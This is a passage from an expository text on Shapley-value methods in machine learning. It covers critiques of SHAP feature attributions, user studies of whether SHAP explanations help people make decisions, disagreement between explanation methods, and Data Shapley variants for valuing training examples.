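When two features matter equally, there is no correct order for them, so a ranking that reverses between two models is not an error about either model. However, it would be a mistake to draw conclusions about the data from the order in a single model. Training the model several times would reveal such unstable rankings.

### Irrelevant features with large SHAP values

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) base another criticism on logic in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. All other features are irrelevant, because one can always guarantee the prediction without them.

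Their main example is a small classifier that works like an alarm. It has a switch, $x_1$, which is 0 when the alarm is on, and three sensors, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. The alarm sounds if it is on and exactly one sensor reads 1. Here all four features are 0, so the alarm is on but silent. Keeping the three sensors at 0 guarantees silence whether the alarm is on or off. Fixing a set of features that leaves out any sensor does not guarantee silence, so the switch is irrelevant.

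If the absent features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the switch has a SHAP value of 0.172 and each sensor has −0.120. The switch has the largest absolute value even though it is irrelevant, because the alarm sounds in 3 of the 16 possible combinations but in 3 of the 8 where the switch is on. Learning that the switch is on therefore doubles the probability that the alarm sounds when the sensor readings are unknown, but has no effect once all three are known.

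The signs of the SHAP values offer a possible defence of them. The switch's value is positive because being on makes an alarm more likely, while the sensors' values are negative because their readings account for the silence. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence, arguing that the switch neither keeps the alarm silent nor has to change for it to sound. Both positions are coherent, but the SHAP value averages over sensor readings that did not occur, so it is the wrong number for someone who asks why the alarm is silent now.

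To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every classifier with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, except the two whose output never changes. There are 65,534 of them, each with 16 possible inputs.

| Mismatch | Classifiers with at least one such input | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero SHAP value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
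| A relevant feature has a SHAP value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise the percentages of classifiers, which make the problem look more common than the percentages of inputs do. Neither set of percentages estimates how common the problem is in trained models, because the count gives every possible classifier equal weight.

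The mismatch in the third row is more serious, because it can hide the only feature that matters. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features and these outputs:

| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Changing $x_2$ has no effect, while changing $x_1$ raises the output to 1.5. Yet the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 0.25. The average output is 0.75, so $x_1$ adds 0.25 if it comes first. If $x_2$ comes first, it raises the expected output to 1.25 and $x_1$ then lowers it by 0.25, so the two contributions of $x_1$ average to 0.

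The error can be arbitrarily large. If the outputs in the top row are $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is still 0 and that of $x_2$ is $\alpha$. The error can also occur without jumps between the outputs. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model, with a limit on how fast its output can change, that has the same average outputs and so the same misleading SHAP values.

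These examples contradict Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 claim that the axioms ensure the contributions reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. The dummy axiom guarantees a value of zero for a feature that never contributes, but a feature that does contribute can also have a value of zero.

### Corrected SHAP scores

The logical critics keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function. Marques-Silva (2026) described their first replacement in a conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. It was the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in $S$ are fixed. This removes the problem for classifiers with more than two classes but not for yes-or-no classifiers. There, it either leaves the SHAP values unchanged or reverses their signs, so the alarm's switch would still rank first.

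The version in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* avoids averages altogether:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The resulting Shapley values are called corrected SHAP scores. In the alarm example, a coalition is worth 1 only if it contains all three sensors, so each sensor gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ alone is sufficient, so it gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Renumbering the classes doesn't change the corrected scores, though it can change ordinary SHAP values.

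Scores from the new value function are never negative, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also do not reflect how much the output changes, except through a threshold that the analyst must choose for models that predict numbers.

The house-price model shows how much this threshold matters. Suppose the house has four trees and no garden has more than ten. If any change in price counts, guaranteeing the prediction requires fixing both floor area and the number of trees, so each gets 1/2. If only changes above \$5,000 count, fixing the floor area is enough, because the number of trees can change the price by at most \$3,000. Floor area then gets 1 and trees get 0. The ordinary SHAP values, \$40,000 for floor area and \$1,000 for trees, are more informative than either answer. The guarantee must also hold for every combination of the other features, including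 off-manifold inputs.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé released nuSHAP, software for estimating these scores, in 2025. It samples orders of the features and checks whether each coalition is sufficient. Checking this over all possible inputs is too slow for complex models, so nuSHAP can use a limited sample of inputs and the model's predictions for them. A coalition then counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches it gets the same prediction.

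This shortcut gives all the features equal scores if no other row in the sample shares the exact value of any feature. The earlier estimates of conditional values from matching rows have the same weakness. Rules that use ranges instead of exact values, an option Marques-Silva mentions, should reduce this problem.

Létoffé and colleagues compared how nuSHAP and SHAP rank features on 11 datasets, using 50 test cases for each tabular dataset and 20 for images of handwritten digits. They measured the overlap between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was about 0 for the digits, 0.2 to 0.5 for many of the tabular datasets, and 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, so their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the rankings overstates the result. The lowest scores tended to come from datasets with many features,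 where two lists of top features have more room to differ. The comparison cannot show which ranking is better, because the two methods define importance differently.

### Which question a SHAP value answers

Defenders of SHAP can say that both critiques test it on questions it was not designed to answer. Kumar and colleagues interpret a set of SHAP values as an answer to "Why $f(x)$ rather than $E[f(X)]$?" and note that Shapley methods are not explicitly meant to show people what to change. Similarly, *Null importance* (2026) argues that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function.

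This defence holds for the formula, but people use SHAP values to answer these other questions. The study of cancer trials used them to decide which rules had no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite work that used SHAP or Integrated Gradients to choose which features to adjust for fairer outcomes.

Even the question "why this outcome?" can have more than one answer. Kumar and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example of beetles that grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. People asked to explain the wings of a beetle with both mutations tend to name the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. This example has the same structure as the glove game, with the temperature as the left glove. The Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation, which puts the temperature first but still divides the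 credit. The sufficiency game gives the same split, so the corrected scores do not capture the preference for naming the temperature either.

SHAP values can support stronger conclusions when the user knows more about the model. If the model is linear, they can reveal its coefficients, as in the house-price model. They can also help when the user knows that the output moves in only one direction as a feature increases, but not which direction. With a single reference input, all of that feature's contributions then have the same sign or are zero. A nonzero SHAP value therefore shows the direction, once the user checks whether the feature is above or below its reference value. The impossibility theorem does not apply to such models because its proof relies on models whose output can rise near the input and fall further away.

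Choosing a closer reference input can also help. Suppose the reference is the same applicant with an income of \$45,000. The SHAP value of income is then −5 at bank A, where the raise would help, and +5 at bank B, where it would hurt. But this is equivalent to querying the model directly at both incomes and subtracting the outputs.

When several features change at once, a Shapley method can divide their combined effect among them. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) does this for the change in a model's output between an input and a chosen alternative, treating small steps in each feature as the players. The shares add up to the whole change in output, but they do not predict what would happen if someone made only part of the change to the input.

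Kumar and colleagues explain that an ordinary Shapley value can differ from the effect of changing one feature alone because that effect is only one of the marginal contributions being averaged. Suppose the bank in the invented loan example used a reference applicant to compute income's SHAP value of 10 points. Changing only the applicant's income to the reference value would lower the predicted risk by 15 points rather than 10.

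## Whether SHAP helps people judge a model

A SHAP value that answers the right question is still useful only if people can understand it and act on it. Researchers have tested whether people understand SHAP values, whether they make better decisions with them, and whether they come to trust a model more than they should. The answers can differ, since someone may read a chart correctly without making better decisions.

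### Do people understand the values?

Lundberg and Lee included two user studies in their 2017 paper, both with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One used the story of the three men who share a prize. In the other, 30 people read about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. They divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1, because each adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, for an average of 1.

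In both studies, people's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with the other methods. This suggests that Shapley's rule matches many people's sense of how to share credit. But the participants knew exactly how the score worked and never had to interpret a SHAP value. The studies therefore do not show whether people can learn about an unfamiliar model from SHAP values.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether someone earns over \$50,000. Five used the charts from the SHAP software, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which can be plotted one feature at a time.

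The task contained six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user compared the chart with averages from the data, found that they matched and concluded, "All's good!" The chart correctly showed how the model behaved, but the model had learned the error in the data.

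Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, 97 of whom saw SHAP charts while the rest saw GAM charts. They asked what the score axis meant in a chart explaining a single prediction. Across both groups, 5.6% described it accurately, 16.4% described it partly, and 23.4% more or less repeated the axis label. Another 54.6% misunderstood it, often taking the scores for the model's predictions. SHAP users did worse than GAM users on multiple-choice questions about their charts and found the task more demanding.

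GAM users had an easier kind of model to explain, so the comparison involves differences between the models as well as the chart styles. Because everyone had one of the tools, neither study shows whether SHAP users noticed more problems than they would have without it.

There is some evidence that Shapley explanations can teach people about a model. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) cites an experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which the explanations helped people predict a model's output. However, people rarely need to predict a model's output in practice. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which success at this task did not indicate whether explanations would help with a real one.

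### Do people make better decisions?

Weerts and colleagues asked 159 people, mainly students, to judge whether a model's positive predictions were correct, much as bank staff do when they review fraud alerts. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten predictions that a person earned over \$50,000. They judged each case first using the person's five features and the model's confidence score, then again with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without the SHAP values and 61% with them. A further statistical test indicated that the true difference was smaller than 5 percentage points.

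The second experiment had 57 participants and used a model that predicted from 13 features whether pupils would pass mathematics. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant difference, but this time the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. The SHAP values did change what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 with them.

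Professionals might make better use of the values than students. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three fraud analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer that were hard for its model to classify. Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent.

| Information available | Payments reviewed | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
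| Payment details and model score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Payment details, model score and SHAP values | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

The analysts became less accurate when they saw the model's score. Adding SHAP values seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts were also faster with the score and SHAP values than with the payment details alone, but they worked through the three stages in the order shown, so practice could explain some of the time saved.

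Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same three analysts in a more realistic setting. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's normal work, and the analysts could pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. Each condition covered 500 payments. The researchers estimated how much revenue wrong decisions would cost, rather than counting correct answers, because approving a large fraudulent order matters more than approving a small one. They also included sham explanations, some random and some irrelevant. They found no evidence that SHAP or the two other explanation methods improved decisions.

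Amarasinghe and colleagues also discuss a more favourable study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthesiologists used records of past operations to judge whether a patient's blood oxygen was about to fall too low. The doctors did better when they saw both predictions and SHAP explanations than when they saw neither. But no doctor saw the predictions alone, so the improvement might have come entirely from the predictions.

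The largest of these comparisons is in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, where 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions on cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Each person saw a model's score, sometimes with one of eight versions of Shapley values and sometimes with no explanation, in random order. No version reliably improved accuracy. With conditional values, for example, the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times the odds with no explanation. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.4, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible.

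SHAP values rarely help with this kind of task, which is not very surprising. They are calculated from the model and its data, so they add no independent evidence that a payment is fraudulent. They can help only by drawing attention to something the reviewer had overlooked or by exposing a bad reason for the score. Weerts and colleagues' first experiment used only five features, so there was little to overlook.

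The studies don't show whether SHAP would help more with hundreds of features or after months of use. Three analysts are also too few to represent a profession, no matter how many payments they review. Most of the tests concern individual decisions, but SHAP might be more useful to developers looking for faults that affect many predictions. Testing this would require a version of Kaur and colleagues' task in which some participants have no explanation tool.

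### The clearest explanations did not score best

Developers often choose between explanation methods using automated measures, which are much cheaper than studies with people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared the two. The table shows which version of Shapley values did best on each measure, and the odds that participants called that version "clear" rather than "confusing", relative to the average version.

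| What the measure rewards | Best-scoring version | Relative odds of "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Credit concentrated on a few features | References chosen by their model output | 0.68 |
| Different explanations when the decision changes | References chosen by their model output | 0.68 |
| Model quickly regains certainty as top features return | References chosen by their model output | 0.68 |
| Model quickly loses certainty as top features are removed | Zero reference | 0.57 |
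| Similar explanations for similar inputs | Uniform random references | 0.79 |

All three winning versions were less clear than average. The clearest version, which draws each absent feature's value separately, had relative odds of 1.52. It came first only on a test of how accurately a fast approximation reproduced the Shapley values, which doesn't measure whether those values make a good explanation.

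Some of the differences in the automated scores were small compared with their variation across datasets, so the exact rankings may not be reliable. But the researchers also analysed individual cases and found that better scores were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although developers often assume that people prefer short explanations.

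### Do people trust the model too much?

In the same experiment, several versions made people more confident without making them more accurate. With conditional values, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 1.58 times the odds with no explanation. The researchers see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Their concern is reasonable, but participants rated confidence in their own decisions, and some may have been too unsure before. A direct test of overreliance would measure how often explanations lead people to accept wrong predictions.

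Kaur and colleagues tested whether people would notice a nonsensical explanation. They gave about half of the survey participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests they did not simply trust any chart. But they were no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. People with more machine learning experience tended to be more cautious.

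SHAP's popularity also seemed to reassure people. One participant in the earlier observation study reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Recent studies of medical staff mostly report trust or satisfaction:

- In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats.
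- In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most of the cardiovascular clinicians interviewed thought SHAP gave an excellent quick overview. Eight wanted to combine it with other explanations, such as examples of what would change the prediction.
- In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a field study, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations. Nurses who viewed them more often tended to be more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.46.

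The nursing study is useful evidence that busy staff will look at explanations voluntarily. It does not show that the explanations made nurses more satisfied, because satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The researchers also did not check whether the nurses understood the explanations. The cardiologists' answers have a similar limitation, since an opinion survey cannot show whether their greater trust is in correct predictions, where it helps, or in wrong ones, where it is dangerous.

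Turning explanations into prose may not make people's decisions more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) analysed about 6,400 decisions that people made with AI predictions, some accompanied by explanations from a language model. People relied more on predictions that came with neutral or mildly persuasive explanations, but the accuracy of their decisions did not change significantly. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested prose based on SHAP values and also found higher confidence without higher accuracy. Its judges were language models, though, so the result may not carry over to people.

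### When explanation methods disagree

Many data scientists compare SHAP with other methods before they trust an explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Almost all knew that the methods' numerical scores were not comparable.

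Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose one method ranks income, late payments and age as the top three features, in that order, and another ranks late payments first, income second and age third. Their feature agreement is 1 because both lists contain the same features, but their rank agreement is 1/3 because only age has the same position in both.

They then compared Kernel SHAP, LIME and four gradient-based methods. For a model that classifies news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For images, the results depended on whether the features were whole regions or single pixels. Kernel SHAP and LIME ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

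Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the house-price model, a house with fewer trees than average has a negative SHAP value for trees but a positive gradient. The signs differ because the gradient describes the effect of adding a tree, while the SHAP value compares the house with the average. A data scientist who compares the signs would mistake this difference for a conflict.

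Krishna and colleagues studied how people resolve disagreements between explanations by showing 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for predictions about criminal defendants. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure does not measure how often methods disagree in general, because Krishna and colleagues chose pairs with varying levels of agreement.

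When Kernel SHAP disagreed with another method, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time. They chose gradient times input, a simpler method, in only 7.0% of its disagreements. The most common reasons for preferring a method were its theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). One participant preferred Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad "based on the paper and axioms".

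The two most common reasons for preferring SHAP, that it satisfies certain axioms and that its explanations are intuitive, are both weak. A method can satisfy its axioms and still not fit the user's question. Choosing the more intuitive explanation is risky when the user wants to find out whether a model behaves in unexpected ways.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday practice described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. That figure covers only the 14 people who said they encountered disagreements in their work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no clear answer, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation reflected the model.

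*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. Users would less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but they would also lose disagreement as a warning sign, since two methods can agree and still both fail to answer the user's question.

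## Valuing training examples by retraining on subsets

Data Shapley doesn't require choosing a replacement for absent features, but it needs a separate training run for every coalition. Randomness in training is another difficulty, because two runs on the same data can produce models of different quality.

### What a data value depends on

The definition by Ghorbani and Zou has three ingredients: a fixed training set of $n$ examples, a learning algorithm, and a performance score such as accuracy on separate test data. The utility $v(S)$ is the score of the model that the algorithm produces from the examples in $S$. If $\Delta_k(i)$ is the average change in utility when example $i$ joins a coalition of $k$ others, Shapley's formula becomes

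$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\Delta_k(i).$$

The value is negative if the example lowers the score on average. A player can also be a batch of examples, such as all the records from one hospital.

Changing any of the three ingredients changes the values. Ghorbani and Zou valued the records of 22 British health centres for predicting ten kinds of cancer, using three kinds of model. The centres' rankings under logistic regression and random forests had an average correlation of about 0.5. The average was about 0.3 between logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and for one cancer the correlation was −0.17. A centre's data therefore have a value only for a particular model and task.

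### The axioms as rules for payment

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, interpret Shapley's axioms as rules for a market where people sell data and a buyer pays for the resulting model. They had in mind a trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted medical records and share what a buyer pays.

In such a market, efficiency means that the sellers receive the whole payment. But someone who only wants to find bad records does not need efficiency, because multiplying every value by the same positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged.

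The dummy axiom requires paying nothing for a record that never changes the score. This is reasonable if the test data cover everything the buyer cares about. But if the test data include no patients with a rare disease, the buyer may pay nothing for a record of that disease, even though it would help such patients later.

Symmetry seems wrong if one record is a copy of another, because the copy earns as much as the original.

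Additivity lets the buyer add up a record's values for separate test cases, but this is less useful if the payment is not a sum over test cases. For example, a hospital that pays only for a model with at least 90% accuracy cannot work out each record's share of the money one test case at a time.

Ghorbani and Zou call their three properties a reasonable starting point and accept that some settings may need other properties. They also say they do not propose paying people exactly what their data are worth by this measure, which leaves out privacy and people's personal connection to their data.

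One of their experiments shows why such payments could be contentious. They divided 60,000 hospital patients into 146 groups by age, sex and race, and valued each group's records for predicting readmission. Older patients' records were worth more than younger patients', and racial minorities' records were worth less. This may be partly because smaller groups supply fewer records, but the payments would still be unequal. Negative values would be even harder to justify, because a patient could owe money for supplying an accurate record.

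### Truncated Monte Carlo

Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling orders, as one can for features, but they stop early in each order:

1. Put the examples in a random order and find the score with no training data.
2. Add the first example, train a model and credit the example with the change in score.
3. Keep adding one example at a time until the score is within a set tolerance of the full model's score.
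4. Credit the remaining examples in this order with zero.
5. Repeat with new orders and average each example's credits until the averages settle.

The tolerance is based on how much one model's score varies across resampled test sets. Score changes below the tolerance are hard to distinguish from noise, so measuring them would waste training runs.

If the score settles after 250 of 1,000 examples, each order takes about 250 training runs instead of 1,000. In tests on artificial data, stopping a quarter of the way through produced rankings that had a correlation of around 0.8 with those from complete orders. Ghorbani and Zou could check the method against exact values only for datasets of 4 to 14 examples, where the correlation was at least 0.98.

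For realistic datasets, guaranteed accuracy is out of reach. Jia and colleagues give a standard bound for sampling complete orders. If an example's contributions lie in a range of width $r$, then the number of orders that keeps every error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is

$$\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and each changes accuracy by at most 50 percentage points in either direction. Keeping all errors below one point with 95% probability then takes about 53,000 orders, or 53 million training runs. An error of one point would still be too large, because if the full model's accuracy is 30 points above chance, the average example is worth only 0.03 points. Estimates are usually more accurate than this worst-case bound implies, but this isn't guaranteed.

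Gradient Shapley, a version that takes less computation, trains the model in a single pass and updates it once for each example. The correlation between its values and those from truncated Monte Carlo was 0.86 for breast cancer records but only 0.57 for pictures of flowers.

An earlier paper from Jia's group, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), samples coalitions instead of orders. Each coalition's score helps estimate the differences in value between examples inside it and those outside. The method then looks for values that fit all these estimates. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) proves that this takes fewer training runs than the original analysis required.

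### The first experiments

Ghorbani and Zou first tested whether low values reveal wrong labels. They changed the labels of 600 of 3,000 emails in a spam dataset, 100 of 1,000 flower pictures and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing. They then inspected the examples in order of value, lowest first. In all three datasets, they found the wrong labels with fewer inspections using Data Shapley than using leave-one-out. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the flowers, where the model was a logistic regression, but was no better than random inspection for the other two.

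The next tests used medical records from UK Biobank, a large health study. For breast cancer and skin cancer, Ghorbani and Zou trained models on 500 patients who developed the disease and 500 who did not. The models were 68.7% accurate for breast cancer and 56.4% accurate for skin cancer. Removing the most valuable patients from the training data made the models worse, while removing the least valuable made them better.

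They also used the values to choose new patients from a pool of 2,000. They trained a second model to predict a patient's value from their record and diagnosis. Adding the patients with the highest predicted values improved accuracy faster than adding patients at random. Recruitment would be harder in practice, because a recruiter would not yet know who was going to develop cancer.

When Ghorbani and Zou valued each health centre's data as a whole for predicting colon cancer, Nottingham's had a clearly negative value. They suggest that this is because age, the strongest predictor overall, did not differ significantly there between patients with and without the disease. That is weak evidence, because one centre has far fewer patients than the whole dataset, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

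Finally, they valued training data by how well it prepared a model for a different kind of data. They trained a model to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion from 1,155 pictures found by web search, and used pictures labelled by experts to calculate the values. Dropping the pictures with negative values and giving more weight to the valuable ones raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%. In a similar test on recognising gender from faces, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 91.5%, and the pictures with negative values all showed men, who were overrepresented. In both tests, though, the improved model benefited from a set of good labels that the original model never used. Researchers disagree about whether high values identify good training sets more generally.

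### A shortcut for nearest neighbours

Jia and colleagues found a way to calculate exact values for $K$-nearest-neighbour classifiers without retraining. Such a classifier stores its training examples and labels a new case by looking at the $K$ most similar ones. For a single test case, they define the utility of a coalition as the number of its $K$ members nearest to that case that have the correct label, divided by $K$.

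Number the examples from the nearest, 1, to the furthest, $n$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the right label for the test case and 0 otherwise. The furthest example matters only if it is among the first $K$ to arrive, which has probability $K/n$. It then adds $c_n/K$, so its value is

$$\phi_n=\frac{c_n}{n}.$$

The other values follow from comparing adjacent examples in the list. In any game, the difference between two players' Shapley values is the average effect of replacing one with the other, taken over coalitions that contain neither, with each coalition size given equal total weight. Replacing example $i+1$ with example $i$ changes the utility only if fewer than $K$ coalition members are closer to the test case than these two. The change is then $(c_i-c_{i+1})/K$.

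To find how often this happens, imagine a random order in which one place is reserved for either $i$ or $i+1$. There are $i-1$ closer examples, and the number that come before the reserved place is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $i-1$. The probability that it is less than $K$ is $\min(K,i)/i$, which gives

$$\phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

With $K=1$ and three examples whose labels are right, wrong and right, from nearest to furthest, the third example's value is $1/3$. The second's is $1/3-1/2=-1/6$, and the first's is $-1/6+1=5/6$. The three values add up to 1, the utility of the full set.

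These numbers follow from the six possible orders. The third example is not used once the others are present, but it arrives first in two orders and gives the right answer both times. The second does harm in only one order, where it arrives after the third and before the first and replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Leave-one-out would give the first example a value of 1 and the others 0, so it would not reveal the wrong label.

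For each test case, most of the computation is sorting the examples by distance. Because Shapley values are additive, the method can then average the values over all test cases. It can also ignore all but the nearest examples. When $K$ is at most 100, for instance, using only the nearest 100 keeps every error within 0.01. Jia and colleagues applied their methods to datasets of up to 10 million examples, and the exact calculation was up to 1,000 times faster than sampling orders.

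The utility can score a coalition too low when it has fewer than $K$ members. If $K=5$, a single correctly labelled example scores only 1/5, although a classifier using only that example would give the right answer. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, propose a utility that better reflects how the classifier performs. Using it takes no more computation and identifies wrong labels better on most of the datasets they tested.

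According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), other researchers have called this shortcut the most practical way to value large datasets. People also use it as a substitute when they want to value data for another kind of model. This can work for finding wrong labels, but the low correlations between the health centres' rankings suggest it is a poor basis for payments.

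### Why rankings change between runs

Neural networks usually start from random weights and process their training data in a random order, so training twice on the same subset gives two different scores. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) found that this noise is large enough in ordinary training that separate runs of the same valuation method rank the data inconsistently.

The noise matters most in large coalitions, where one more example has little effect. If retraining on the same data changes accuracy by half a point, a single comparison can't detect a contribution of 0.03 points. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) found a similar problem even without randomness in training, because an example's contribution also depends on which other examples are in the dataset. In datasets of 200 examples with 10% of the labels changed, the wrongly labelled examples contributed much less than the others to small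 coalitions, but the two groups were indistinguishable in coalitions of more than 150.

Data Shapley gives all coalition sizes equal weight, so much of each value comes from sizes where the signal is weak. Leave-one-out is worse because it uses only the largest size.

### Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

Both methods respond by changing the weights. If one drops efficiency and keeps the other axioms, the possible rules are the semivalues, which have the form

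$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}p_k\,\Delta_k(i),$$

where the weights $p_k$ add up to 1. Data Shapley is the semivalue with $p_k=1/n$ for every size.

Beta Shapley takes its weights from the beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters:

$$p_k=\binom{n-1}{k}\frac{B(k+\beta,\;n-1-k+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

Here $B$ is the beta function. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives Data Shapley. Raising $\alpha$ moves weight to small coalitions. Raising $\beta$ moves weight to large ones and brings the result closer to leave-one-out.

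Data Banzhaf gives every coalition the same weight, like the equal-weight average in the glove game. There are more coalitions of middling size than of any other, so those sizes get the most weight:

$$p_k=\binom{n-1}{k}\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}.$$

The three-example classifier shows how the methods differ:

| Method | Weight on coalitions of 0, 1 and 2 | Values, nearest to furthest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
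| Data Shapley | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.83, −0.17, 0.33 | 1 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Beta Shapley, α = 16 and β = 1 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.95, −0.05, 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

*Data Banzhaf* measures robustness by a "safety margin", the largest disturbance to the performance scores that cannot change the order of any two examples. The paper proves that Data Shapley has a larger margin than leave-one-out, and that Data Banzhaf's margin is exponentially larger than either.

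Suppose there are ten training examples, and each coalition's score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise in an example's value then has a standard deviation of 1.41 points for leave-one-out, 0.22 for Data Shapley and 0.06 for Data Banzhaf. Data Shapley is noisier than Data Banzhaf because it gives a tenth of its weight to the example's contribution to the empty coalition and another tenth to its contribution to the full set of other examples, each of which is a single noisy comparison. Data Banzhaf weights all 512 comparisons equally, so the noise mostly averages out.

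This calculation requires training on every coalition, which is impossible for large datasets. But Data Banzhaf is also convenient to estimate. An example's value is the average score of random coalitions that contain it minus the average score of those that don't, so every trained model helps to estimate every example's value. However, when there are many examples, Data Banzhaf gives nearly all the weight to coalitions containing about half the data, where each example's contribution may already be small.

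Kwon and Zou tested Beta Shapley by using it to look for wrong labels in 15 datasets. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the wrong labels and raises few false alarms.

| Method | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Beta Shapley, α = 16 and β = 1 | 0.458 |
| Contribution to coalitions of one example | 0.442 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 |
| Nearest-neighbour shortcut | 0.409 |
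| Leave-one-out | 0.178 |

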